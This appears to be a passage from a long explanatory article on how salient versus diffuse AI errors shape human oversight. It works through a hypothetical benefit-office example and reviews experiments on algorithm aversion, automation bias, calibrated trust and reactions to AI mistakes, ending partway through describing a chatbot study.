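# How single memorable errors, rather than overall accuracy, shape human oversight of AI

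## What can one error tell an overseer, and what can only a count tell?

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight of AI as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system's operation and output and intervene to reduce its risks. They judge oversight by whether harms become rarer and milder. The EU AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk systems. Providers must supply these systems in a form that lets overseers understand their limits, notice anomalies, override outputs and stop the system (European Commission, *Article 14*). An overseer is anyone who reviews an AI system's outputs, monitors it, chooses it or audits it.

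Overseers see a system's mistakes one at a time. From a single mistake, they learn that the system can fail in that way and how bad the failure is for the person affected, and they sometimes get a clue to the cause. They can't learn how often the failure happens, however closely they examine the case, because the same mistake could come from a system that makes it once in ten years or once an hour.

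Researchers compared human and statistical judgement as early as the 1920s, in work on parole. The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed 20 forecasting studies, on topics such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that statistical rules did better than people. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that this kind of result holds almost by definition once everyone agrees to judge predictions on average, because if the future resembles the past, the rule that scores best on past cases is the one to use. But judging on average is a choice, and anyone who thinks one kind of mistake matters more than another has to build that difference into the score.

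### Two models in one office

Take an office that decides 10,000 applications for a benefit every month, 2,000 of them from rural applicants. It can use either of two AI models. Model A gets 400 decisions wrong, and the errors fall evenly on rural and other applicants. Two of the 400 are absurd: in each, the model refuses a living applicant as dead. Model B gets 600 wrong, none of them absurd, but 300 fall on the 2,000 rural applicants and 300 on the other 8,000. (The numbers are imaginary, and they assume that a full re-examination of a file would settle what the right decision was.)

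| Per month | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions, of 10,000 | 400 (4%) | 600 (6%) |
| Wrong decisions, of 2,000 rural applicants | 80 (4%) | 300 (15%) |
| Wrong decisions, of 8,000 other applicants | 320 (4%) | 300 (3.75%) |
| Absurd decisions | 2 | 0 |

*Aggregate accuracy* is the share of cases in a defined set that the system gets right. Model A's is 96% and model B's is 94%. In Recht's notation, it is the average over those cases of a score S(p, y), which is 1 when the prediction p matches the actual outcome y and 0 when it doesn't. So refusing a living person as dead lowers model A's accuracy by one ten-thousandth, the same amount as a slip in a borderline income calculation.

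Averaging can also hide who bears the errors. *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness in Law Enforcement* (Alsayed, 2026) reports on a classifier that was about 75% accurate overall. Its false negative rate, the share of positive cases it missed, ranged from about 11% in one age group to about 50% in another. Alsayed founded an AI assurance firm and so has a commercial interest in closer auditing, but the arithmetical point does not depend on that.

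A *salient error* is a single mistake that people notice and remember because it is absurd, severe or surprising. Model A's two "dead" applicants are an example. A *diffuse error* is a systematic fault spread thinly over many cases, each of which looks acceptable alone. Suppose model B undervalues seasonal farm work. Each refusal letter cites a plausible income figure and a real rule, so a caseworker who reads only one sees an ordinary close call.

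Both terms describe how a mistake looks to people, not how much harm it does. A farm worker whom model B wrongly refuses may lose as much money as the applicant whom model A took for dead. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), people who watch a running system need a signal that separates bad actions from unusual ones. Model A's absurd refusals are both bad and unusual, while model B's rural refusals are bad but routine for that model.

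### Four kinds of oversight work

*Reviewing single outputs* means reading one decision, ideally before it takes effect, and accepting, correcting or rejecting it. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) concentrates on oversight at this stage because a person can still prevent the harm. People who rate a language model's answers to train it do similar work. *Scalable oversight* refers to attempts to help people supervise AI systems whose work is hard for them to check. In that setting, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the judge faces a system that is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time."

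A reviewer sees individual cases in detail, but only a small share of them. A caseworker who handles 500 of the office's files in a month, assigned at random, will get about 20 wrong decisions under model A and about 30 under model B. The chance that those 500 files include either of the two "dead" applicants is roughly one in ten.

*Monitoring over time* means following the system's behaviour across many cases. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight. Their examples include a designer who watches for drift (a change in a model's performance over time) and someone who checks fairness between groups across many decisions. This kind of monitoring scales well, but it is slow to reveal harm to an individual, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes of oversight "over the loop", where people supervise the whole operation. A person reading monthly tables could spot model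 B's rural refusals and still not hear about a "dead" applicant until the complaint arrived.

*Choosing between systems* usually happens before deployment, or when an office is considering a replacement. To choose between A and B, a manager needs both models' results on the same set of applications. Often the manager instead has months of first-hand stories about the model in use and a supplier's summary of the other one.

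*Auditing* means reviewing past decisions to find out how many were wrong and in what ways. In a *random audit*, the auditor checks cases chosen by chance, so the results estimate the error rate across all cases. An auditor who starts from complaints may find serious faults sooner, but the share of errors among complaints is a poor estimate of the share among all 10,000 applications, because many people never complain and those who do had some reason to suspect a mistake.

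One person can do more than one of these jobs. In Gaube and colleagues' account, the same radiologist can correct an AI tool's report on one patient and also pass a pattern of errors to the people who maintain the tool. Problems arise when someone uses the evidence from one job to do another, for instance by choosing a model based on the few mistakes they saw as a reviewer.

### How an overseer can go wrong

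*Algorithm aversion* means choosing a human over a more accurate algorithm, especially after seeing the algorithm err. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) studies this in experiments and illustrates it with a drive to work. A driver who leaves the usual route on a hunch and arrives 20 minutes late thinks little of it, but if a satnav makes the same mistake, many drivers become reluctant to use it again. In the benefit office, a manager would show algorithm aversion by dropping model A after the "dead" applicants and giving the files back to caseworkers who get 800 a month wrong. Dropping model A for model B may come from the same impulse, but it isn't strictly algorithm aversion, because no human takes over.

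*Automation bias* means following an automated system's wrong output, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Skitka's *Automation*, a report on research for NASA, calls the first a commission error and the second an omission error. A caseworker would make a commission error by signing a refusal the system recommended although a document in the file contradicts it, and an omission error by overlooking a forged payslip because no warning appeared on the screen. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, describe a real case in which the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground.

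*Over-reliance* is accepting AI output that is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting AI output that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses these definitions and treats automation bias and algorithm aversion as possible sources of the two errors. Some researchers define the terms more narrowly. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a person first decides alone and then sees the AI's advice, and over-reliance means switching from a right answer to a wrong one. This definition counts only errors that the advice caused. Under the broader definition, a caseworker who follows wrong advice to refuse an applicant is over-relying even if they would have refused anyway, and the applicant is wrongly refused in either case.

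The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer identifies as wrong. If reviewers spot 100 of model A's 400 errors, their catch rate is 25%. The idea belongs to signal detection theory, the study of how people pick out a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this theory to overseers who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs. Signal detection theory also measures the rate of false alarms, which can matter more than the catch rate in oversight. For example, a reviewer who rejects every output has a catch rate of 100% but also rejects all the correct ones.

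Suppose reviewers catch half of model A's 400 errors and wrongly reject 5% of its 9,600 correct decisions. If they reverse every decision they reject, they fix 200 errors but create 480 new ones. The office ends the month with 680 wrong decisions, where the model alone would have left 400. A more accurate system leaves reviewers fewer errors to catch, so it takes fewer false alarms to cancel the benefit of their review.

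*Calibrated trust* is confidence in a system that matches how often it is right on the kind of case at hand. Lee and See call it overtrust when confidence exceeds what the system can do, and distrust when confidence falls short. They also ask whether a person's trust follows the system's ability at a particular function or moment, or attaches to the system as a whole. An overseer who expects model B to be right 94% of the time on every kind of file is correct about the average, but overtrusts the model on rural files, where it is right 85% of the time, and slightly distrusts it on other files, where it is right 96.25% of the time.

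### Why the worse record can look like the better one

Suppose the office runs model A for a month. Two applicants learn that the office has recorded them as dead. One disputes it at the counter, the other calls a newspaper, and soon every caseworker knows both stories, including the great majority who never handled either file. The other 398 errors look like ordinary refusals and approvals, so few people remember them. Under model B, 600 applicants get a wrong decision, but none of the errors is strange enough to retell. A person who judges by remembered incidents compares two with zero and prefers B. That person may be careful and may recall every incident accurately, but the incidents they remember are a sample selected for strangeness.

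Incident logs are of limited help because they include only the errors that somebody caught. If model A makes 400 errors and model B makes 600, but B's are harder to spot, reviewers might catch 25% of A's and 15% of B's. The log would then list 100 errors for A and 90 for B, so B would look better despite making more errors. To tell a low error rate from a low catch rate, someone has to examine decisions that nobody flagged or complained about.

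The rural problem is even harder to see. If the office found all 600 of model B's errors, it would see that half involved rural applicants, which would look almost reassuring. The disparity appears only when someone divides each half by the number of applicants in that group, 2,000 rural and 8,000 non-rural, and finds that rural applicants face four times the error rate. Rereading the 600 files would never show this, because the calculation also requires counting the 9,400 files without errors.

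Outside the rural group, model B makes 300 errors to model A's 320. A caseworker who handles only town applicants and keeps an accurate tally for long enough will correctly conclude that B is slightly better for those applicants. The conclusion is wrong only if someone extends it to the whole office.

A count by group may not show why a gap exists. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that when evaluations report performance separately for each subgroup, a gap can arise from differences in the make-up of the groups. If model B mishandles seasonal income wherever it occurs, and rural applicants have more of it, comparing rural and town applicants with similar incomes would shrink the gap and suggest that the income calculation needs repair. Until it was repaired, 15% of decisions on rural applicants would still be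 wrong.

These figures don't settle how bad a given mistake is. Somebody could know them all and still prefer model B because they think an office must never tell a living person that they are dead. But they can use the figures to work out what that preference implies. If an ordinary error has a weight of 1 and an absurd one a weight of w, model A's errors add up to 398 + 2w a month and model B's to 600. B is then better only if w is greater than 101, which means one absurd refusal would have to be worse than a hundred ordinary wrong decisions. The threshold would be higher still if the calculation also counted against B that half of its errors fall on a fifth of the applicants.

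## Do people punish an algorithm more than a person for a mistake?

In several experiments, people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, and this drop was larger than the drop in their reliance on a person who made a mistake. They also tended to blame the algorithm less than the person. Whether the larger drop was unreasonable depends on what people believed beforehand, and the best-known experiments contain more information about those beliefs than their main result suggests.

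### The 2015 experiments

Dietvorst and colleagues named algorithm aversion in a 2015 paper with five experiments. In Study 1, 361 people in a university laboratory played business school admissions officers. They read the files of real past applicants, with details such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, and predicted how well each student had done, as a percentile among classmates. The researchers had also built a statistical model from the same data, and told participants that "thoughtful analysts" had made it.

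Before the paid forecasts, one group made forecasts for 15 applicants and learned the right answer each time. A second group saw the model's 15 forecasts with the right answers, a third saw both its own forecasts and the model's, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then faced ten forecasts that paid $1 each if they were within 5 percentiles of the truth. Each participant had to choose in advance whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten, and this choice was the main result.

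The other studies varied this design. Study 2 showed all 206 participants both sets of forecasts and varied the payment rule. Studies 3a and 3b, with 410 and 1,036 people online, changed the task to ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers. After ten practice rounds, participants made one paid forecast, which earned $1 for the exact rank and 15 cents less for every rank of error. Study 4 repeated Study 1 with 354 people, but the human alternative was a stranger who had taken part in Study 1.

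The model forecast more accurately than the humans in all five studies. The humans' average error was 15–29% larger than the model's when forecasting business students' performance and 90–97% larger when forecasting airline ranks. In Study 3a's practice rounds, people missed by 8.5 ranks on average and the model by 4.3. But in all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model forecast chose it less often than those who hadn't. Seeing the human forecast did not significantly reduce the share who chose the human.

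Participants who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts had the best evidence for comparing them, and 610 of those 741 people (83%) saw the model beat the human. This group was still among the least likely to choose the model. Dietvorst and colleagues excluded the other 17% to check whether they were responsible. The effect held in Studies 1, 3b and 4 but was no longer statistically significant in Study 3a. The sizes of these tests imply that only 61 of the 90 people who saw both in Study 1 saw the model win, compared with 92 of 99 in Study 3a. A modestly better model may not come out ahead over only fifteen forecasts, so about a third of that group in Study 1 had no first-hand reason to prefer it.

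Participants also rated their confidence in each forecaster on a five-point scale. In all four studies, people who had seen the model perform were less confident in it, by about 0.55 points in Study 1, 0.17 in Study 3a, 0.33 in Study 3b and 0.43 in Study 4. Confidence in the human barely changed in the first three studies and fell significantly only in Study 4, by about 0.18 points. Study 4 was the only one in which the human forecaster was someone other than the participant, so some of the leniency towards humans in the other studies may be leniency towards oneself. Participants were also more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, although Dietvorst and colleagues advise caution about comparing separate experiments.

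### What participants learned from the errors

A person who loses confidence in a forecaster after seeing it fail may simply have been too confident before. Study 1 allows a check on this, because participants guessed how often the model's and the humans' forecasts were within 5 percentiles of the truth. Each forecast that accurate paid $1, out of a possible $10. The model's forecasts would have earned $1.78 on average, a success rate of about 18%, and the humans' would have earned $1.38, or about 14%. Random guessing would succeed roughly 10% of the time.

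| Group in Study 1 | Guess for the model | Guess for oneself | Model's perceived lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw neither | 46.5% | 37.0% | 9.5 points |
| Saw only their own forecasts | 47.6% | 27.2% | 20.4 points |
| Saw only the model's forecasts | 28.2% | 32.7% | −4.4 points |
| Saw both | 36.7% | 31.6% | 5.1 points |
| **Actual hit rate** | **17.8%** | **13.8%** | **4.0 points** |

Everyone was too optimistic about both forecasters. People who had not seen the model guessed that it would hit about 47% of the time, more than two and a half times the true rate. Those who had seen only the model guessed 28%. Their loss of confidence made their estimates much more accurate, though still too high.

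Participants had watched a model built from past students' records miss about four times in five, which is good evidence that the task is hard for anybody. But they still expected to be right 33% of the time themselves, when in fact they were less accurate than the model.

People who saw only their own forecasts made the same mistake in the other direction. They lowered their guess for themselves to 27% and left the model's at about 48%, which doubled the model's perceived lead. On this measure, people lowered their guess for whichever forecaster they had watched and learned little about the other. This seems to be weaker evidence of a specific bias against algorithms than the confidence ratings are.

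People's choices between the two forecasters are harder to justify. The group that saw both forecasters perform estimated the model's lead at 5 points, close to the actual 4, but was among the least likely to bet on it. Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the two forecasters bet on the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform. It seems people would use the model only if they thought it was clearly better than the human.

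There are reasons to treat these guesses with caution. Participants made them after choosing, so some may have adjusted their guesses to fit their choice. The averages could also hide a lot of disagreement within each group. The wrong choice cost a participant in Study 1 only 40 cents on average, and someone might willingly give that up to enjoy backing their own judgement. A wish to keep some control might matter too. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model when they could adjust its forecasts slightly.

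Some participants may have had a more defensible reason for sticking with the human. When Dietvorst and colleagues asked them to compare humans and the model on particular abilities, they rated humans as better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. If that's true, the same error should count more against a model, because the model will keep making it. But participants got no feedback during the paid rounds of these experiments, so the human couldn't learn from mistakes made in them.

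Self-confidence also affected the choice. In Study 2, some participants earned money for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the truth, a much easier target than 5 percentiles. They chose the model less often than participants under the other payment rules. They were about as confident in the model as everyone else, but more confident in themselves (3.20 against 2.67 on the five-point scale). A manager who finds the work easy might also reject a model out of self-confidence, without thinking any worse of it.

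People also have inflated expectations of algorithms outside the laboratory. In *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring and recidivism prediction* (2021), a representative survey of 3,086 people in Germany, most respondents underestimated how often such algorithms err. They were willing to accept even fewer errors than they expected. The first few mistakes of almost any system are likely to disappoint someone with those expectations, even if the system performs as its developers said it would.

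### The same mistake under two labels

In the 2015 experiments, the model's errors were smaller on average than the humans'. This makes the preference for humans more striking, but because the errors differed, the experiments don't show how people would respond if a human and an algorithm made the same mistake.

Prahl and Van Swol (2017), in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, came close to isolating the effect of whether a computer or a person makes the mistake. Their participants made 14 forecasts about running operating theatres, such as the average length of an operation, and received advice that they believed came from either a computer or a person. The advice was good until the sixth round, when everyone got the same bad advice. They found no general preference for human advice, but after the bad round, participants who believed their adviser was a computer reduced their use of its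 advice more than those who believed it was a person. Both advisers had the same record and made the same error in the same round, so the difference must come from what people think an error by a computer means.

Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova (2021), in *To err is human, not algorithmic*, asked about a wider range of reactions. Their participants read about John, whom either a human or an algorithm had wrongly turned down for a job or a mortgage. The analysis covered 709 people, who answered on five-point scales:

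| Reaction to the same error | By an algorithm | By a human |
|---|---|---|
| The error is acceptable | 2.59 | 2.81 |
| Negative feelings | 3.21 | 3.04 |
| Blame | 3.38 | 3.81 |
| Forgiveness | 2.47 | 2.75 |
| Accountability | 3.23 | 3.85 |
| Stop using it / fire the person | 3.38 | 2.44 |

People found the algorithm's error slightly less acceptable than a person's and were much more inclined to get rid of the algorithm, but they blamed it less and held it less accountable. They also forgave it less, and Renier and colleagues suggest that people reserve both blame and forgiveness for humans. The gap in the last row is the largest, but it should carry less weight than its size suggests. Firing a person takes away their living, whereas switching off an algorithm harms nobody directly, so a participant could judge the two errors equally bad and still answer the two questions differently.

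A company may even suffer less when its algorithm is at fault. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) studied consumers' reactions to brands after harmful errors and, according to the American Marketing Association's *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021), found people more forgiving of algorithms than of humans in marketing failures. A customer can forgive a company and still want it to stop using the algorithm, so this finding is compatible with the results from Renier and colleagues, whose participants were about equally willing to keep using the company whether a person or an algorithm had wronged John.

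Much of the harshness towards algorithms may come from their being new to a role. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) reports two studies with 1,199 people. In one, participants read that a college admissions decision-maker, when tested, had failed to identify 16 of the 30 students who had not graduated. Tariq and colleagues varied whether a human officer or an algorithm had made these errors, and separately whether the college normally used humans or algorithms.

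When humans were the normal method, 55% of participants still recommended human officers after reading that an officer had missed the 16 students, but only 11% recommended algorithms after an algorithm had missed the same number. When algorithms were the normal method, the figures were 18% for humans and 19% for algorithms. In the other study, on finding faulty loudspeakers, the preference reversed when algorithms were the normal method. After an error, 31% still favored the algorithm and 7% the human.

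Participants' ratings of how serious the mistake was changed less. They rated the algorithm's errors as worse than a person's even when using algorithms was described as normal, although in the admissions study the gap shrank from 0.78 to 0.31 points on a six-point scale. To make a method seem normal, Tariq and colleagues described it as ten years old, used by 85% of the field and essential to the system. Participants could reasonably take those facts as evidence that the method works or would be expensive to replace, so the results don't prove a blind attachment to the familiar. But they suggest that the benefit office's managers might judge model A more harshly in its first month than in its tenth year for the same mistake about the "dead" applicant.

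In all of these studies, participants knew that a mistake had happened. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) left participants to notice the mistake themselves. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, and told them that either a colleague or an AI system had given it. The mark was always wrong, because the work deserved 8 in the harsh version and 2 in the lenient version. A checklist beside the exercise showed which answers were correct. The teachers then gave their own mark.

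The AI label made teachers less willing to correct harsh marks and made no significant difference with lenient ones. If teachers were simply suspicious of algorithms, the label should have made them quicker to overrule the mark. When a colleague had supposedly given the harsh mark of 5, teachers' own marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair one, compared with 1.59 points when the AI had supposedly given it. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased this gap by 0.30 points, or 22%.

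Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of this effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI as able and responsible. The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect, because teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions, and they gave these ratings only after they had given their marks. But the experiment does show that the same label can make people harsher on a mistake they know about and softer on one they have to find.

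### When people prefer the algorithm

Some researchers find that people start out favouring algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used a method that is common in research on advice. A participant makes an estimate, receives advice and then revises the estimate. The *weight on advice* is the distance the participant moved towards the advice, divided by the distance they could have moved:

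weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Logg and colleagues found that people gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person. Weight is how far someone moves toward the advice, so a person who first says 100, hears 140 and settles on 120 has given it a weight of 0.5. The result held for a numerical estimate about an image and for forecasts of song popularity and romantic attraction. *Theory of Machine* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, reports that researchers asked to predict the results expected the opposite. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, as participants did in most of the 2015 experiments.

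These findings conflict with the 2015 paper less than the titles suggest. People in the 2015 control groups, who had seen no forecasts, were also more confident in the model than in the human (3.04 against 2.70 in Study 1). Logg and colleagues' participants were in a similar position, since they had advice but no record of its mistakes. Both teams found that people who have not seen an algorithm's errors tend to favour it, and Dietvorst and colleagues also tested people who had seen them.

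Seeing an algorithm make a mistake does not always end people's preference for algorithms. Logg and colleagues cite experiments from the late 1990s in which people agreed more with an argument about a logic problem when they thought it came from a computer system, and continued to do so after seeing the system err. People's preferences before any error also vary with the task. Earlier studies found that people relied more on friends than on software for recommendations of books, films and jokes.

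Dietvorst and colleagues ran the strongest direct replication of their 2015 result themselves. Study 3b repeated Study 3a with about two and a half times as many participants, and the effect appeared again. They say they ran it because some similar studies before Study 3a had given weaker results. Those weaker results suggest that the effect on the airline task may be smaller than Study 3a alone would indicate.

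In a more recent preregistered experiment, *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), people evaluated answers to economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. Participants did not systematically favor the human answers. However, they were not deciding whether to return to a source that had made a mistake, so the result is stronger evidence against a general dislike of algorithms than against the pattern from 2015.

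### The hope of a near-perfect answer

Dietvorst and Bharti proposed a different explanation in 2020, that people have diminishing sensitivity to error. A small miss instead of a perfect answer bothers them more than the same amount of error added to a big miss. Someone who feels errors this way will accept worse average accuracy in exchange for a better chance of an almost perfect answer.

Suppose a model's forecast of a state's rank is always off by 4, while a person's is exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half. The model has the smaller average error, 4 compared with 5. But if the pain of an error grows with its square root, each of the model's errors causes 2 units of pain, while the person's forecasts cause 0 half the time and about 3.2 the other half, or 1.6 on average. Anyone who feels errors this way will choose the person, without any false belief about either forecaster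 or special resentment of machines. This preference should be strongest on unpredictable tasks, where even the best model rarely gets very close.

A visible error fits this account because people learn from it how unpredictable the task is. Someone who expected the model to be nearly perfect realizes that it won't be, and may then prefer a riskier forecaster who has some chance of being nearly perfect.

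The 2015 data only partly fit the theory. In Study 3b, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to get 30.4 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to get 16.7, while the true figures were 6.0 and 2.2. People who had seen only the model's forecasts expected 15.2 from the model and 9.1 from themselves. The model's expected lead was therefore about 6 states in this group, compared with about 14 in the first, a difference in the direction the theory predicts. But both groups still expected the model to get more states exactly right, and people in every group thought it more likely than the human to make a perfect prediction, so a person who cared only about that chance should have picked the model.

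Dietvorst and colleagues also looked separately at people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right. In this group, 63% of those who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. So seeing the model's errors put some people off even when they still thought it was more likely to give a perfect answer. This isn't a decisive test of the 2020 account, because the questions were about perfect answers. People may also care about near misses, and their expectations about those could have been different.

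Study 1 paid only for forecasts accurate to within 5 percentiles, so participants had a reason to ignore average error and hope for near-perfect answers. But the model still gave them a better chance of such answers. One version of Study 2 paid according to average error, which removed most of the reward for gambling on a perfect answer, and people were still reluctant to use the model.

### General reluctance and loss of confidence after an error

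People may choose a human over an algorithm because they were reluctant to use the algorithm from the start, or because they turned against it after seeing it fail. To measure the second effect, researchers have to compare the confidence of people who saw an error with that of people who didn't, for both an algorithm and a human, and then compare the two drops. Most research on attitudes to AI isn't designed to do this.

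Two teams published meta-analyses in 2025, each pooling more than 160 studies. They report results as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual responses. Here a negative d means that people favour the human.

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They argue that people prefer AI only when they consider it more capable than humans and see no need for the decision to consider individual circumstances. Where both conditions held, people favoured AI slightly (d = 0.27). Otherwise, they favoured humans by a larger margin (d = −0.50). MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as an example of the first kind of task, and therapy and job interviews as examples of the second. The benefit office's work has features of both, since it processes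 thousands of similar files but each applicant may feel that theirs is a special case.

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average preference for humans (d = −0.21). If one person rated an AI and another rated a human, the AI would get the higher rating about 44% of the time, assuming the ratings follow a bell curve. Results varied widely, and the paper gives a plausible range for a new study of −1.20, a strong preference for humans, to 0.78, a strong preference for AI.

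The preference for humans has also weakened. The average was −0.42 for studies from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 for those from 2020 onwards. In the later group, people's judgements of AI's competence showed no preference (0.02), but their behaviour still favoured humans a little (−0.19). The newest studies in the analysis date from 2023, so the analysis doesn't cover how people react to the much more capable systems released since.

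Participants' preferences also depended on what they knew about the AI's performance. When the AI performed worse than the human, the average was −0.53. When it performed better, the average was −0.11, too close to zero to distinguish from no preference. But the typical study in this literature asks people how they feel about an AI they know little about. Zehnle and colleagues had no performance comparison to record for 275 of the 440 results, and only 52 results came from studies in which participants' choices affected what they earned.

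Neither team separated studies in which people had seen the AI make a mistake from studies in which they hadn't. The analysis in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* includes the 2015 experiments and studies by Prahl and Van Swol, Logg and colleagues, and Renier and colleagues, according to its supplement. The influences it tested include whether the AI was a robot, the quality of the study and the country's unemployment rate, but not whether people had seen an error. In Qin and colleagues' framework, a visible failure could matter by making the AI seem less capable. But the framework classifies whole decision contexts, so two groups doing the same task fall into the same category even if one of them has just watched the AI fail.

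The shrinking average is therefore weak evidence about overseers, whose job exposes them to errors. People may have become more willing to try an AI system without becoming more tolerant of its mistakes. In the 2015 experiments, participants who had seen no forecasts were already more confident in the model than in the human.

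## Which mistakes cost a system the most trust?

In experiments, people have lost more trust in AI systems after mistakes that look stupid by human standards, and after mistakes made with high confidence. The evidence on stupid-looking mistakes is mixed, though. One experiment varied both the kind and number of errors, and only the number clearly changed what people would pay to use the system.

An overseer can react only to errors they recognise. If model A rejects a living applicant as dead, anyone who meets the applicant can see the mistake, but only someone who redoes the sum can spot an error in an income calculation. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) notes that knowledge of a subject can affect both people's trust in a system and their confidence in detecting its errors. The severity of an error also matters. *Second Chance for a First Impression?*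 (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) cites research on self-driving cars in which failing to detect an obstacle affected trust more than a false alarm did.

Errors on easy tasks are recognisable and surprising, because people know the right answer and expect any competent system to give it. In most of the experiments below, researchers told participants which outputs were wrong, so the results measure how people react to such errors but not how often they would notice them.

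### Failing an easy task

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people judge an AI system much as they would a student taking a test. In this model, people can see how difficult each task is, but they can't see the system's ability, which they assume is a single overall level. They also assume that a more able system is more likely to succeed at any task, and that any system is more likely to succeed at an easier one.

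Suppose strong caseworkers get 98% of easy files and 60% of hard files right, weak ones get 80% and 20% right, and a manager thinks a new caseworker is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the newcomer gets a hard file wrong, the chance that they are strong drops from 50% to 33%, because weak caseworkers fail hard files twice as often as strong ones. If the newcomer gets an easy file wrong, the chance drops to 9%, because weak caseworkers fail easy files ten times as often. Success is stronger evidence on a hard file, where it raises the chance to 75%, than on an easy one, where it raises the chance only to 55%.

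People go a step further when they assume that whatever is hard for humans is also hard for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux call this *human projection* and write it as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

If λ is 0, the person knows exactly which tasks are hard for the system, and if it is 1, they judge difficulty entirely by what is hard for people. A caseworker who mistook a living applicant for a dead one would probably be careless with other files too, but Model A might make the same mistake because of one badly matched register entry and still calculate incomes well.

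To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for humans did not predict the AI's results. They used 414 multiple-choice questions from international school maths tests, ranging from fourth grade to high school. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right, compared with 67% for adults on a survey platform. Its results did not correlate with how hard the questions were for humans, and it missed about a fifth of them at every level. Newer models are far better at maths, but the experiment studied the people predicting the answers.

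In one study, 911 people estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered particular questions correctly. Their average estimate was 80%, almost exactly its actual accuracy. But they gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest, though its actual success rate hardly varied between them.

Participants then estimated ChatGPT's chance on one hard question, saw its result on a different question, and revised their estimate. As the theory predicts, they lowered their estimates more after it failed an easy question than after it failed a hard one. But the effect was modest. The published regression implies a gap of about 5 percentage points between a typical easy failure and a typical hard one, compared with about 13 points between an easy success and a hard success. The effect may have been modest because, as Dreyfuss and Raux suggest, people also reason directly from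 one task to a similar one. Participants were always predicting the result on a hard question, so a failure on an easy one may have seemed less relevant.

Projection can also make people trust a system too much. In a second experiment, participants decided 60 times whether to give a maths problem to a human or an AI, and saw after each decision whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school problems, while the AI solved 66% of both. At the end, participants chose who would solve ten more problems of each type. The best choice was humans for the grade-school problems and the AI for the high-school problems, which would get about 14.4 of the 20 right on average, compared with 13.2 if the AI did them all.

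Half the participants dealt with "Morgan", an AI with a name, a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The others dealt with a "black box" without these features. In the Morgan group, 34% used the AI for everything and 55% made the best choice, compared with 15% and 73% in the black-box group. People who saw Morgan beat humans at hard problems seem to have been more likely to assume it would beat them at easy ones. The groups had only 59 and 58 people. In an earlier, larger sample, people with the black box were also less likely to use the AI for everything, but they were no more likely to make the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think many people in that sample misjudged which problems were hard for humans, so they labelled the problems by school level in the second one.

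Their theory also implies that people who stop using an AI system can stay wrong about it indefinitely, because they no longer see its results. If the benefit office dropped model A over the "dead" applicants, the managers would never learn that the model would have decided thousands of files correctly.

The third experiment came closest to a real choice about whether to use a system. It used Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. Dewey matches each question to an answer that staff have already checked, so when it fails, it usually gives good advice on the wrong question. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might be told where in the car to install one, or which brands of baby food there are. Neither answer helps, but a person would be more likely to make the first mistake.

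Dreyfuss and Raux found five pairs of real conversations. In each pair, parents had asked the same thing and received answers that other parents rated equally useless, but one misunderstanding was much more reasonable than the other. They then showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful conversations followed by two useless ones. Half saw the more reasonable failures and half saw the less reasonable ones.

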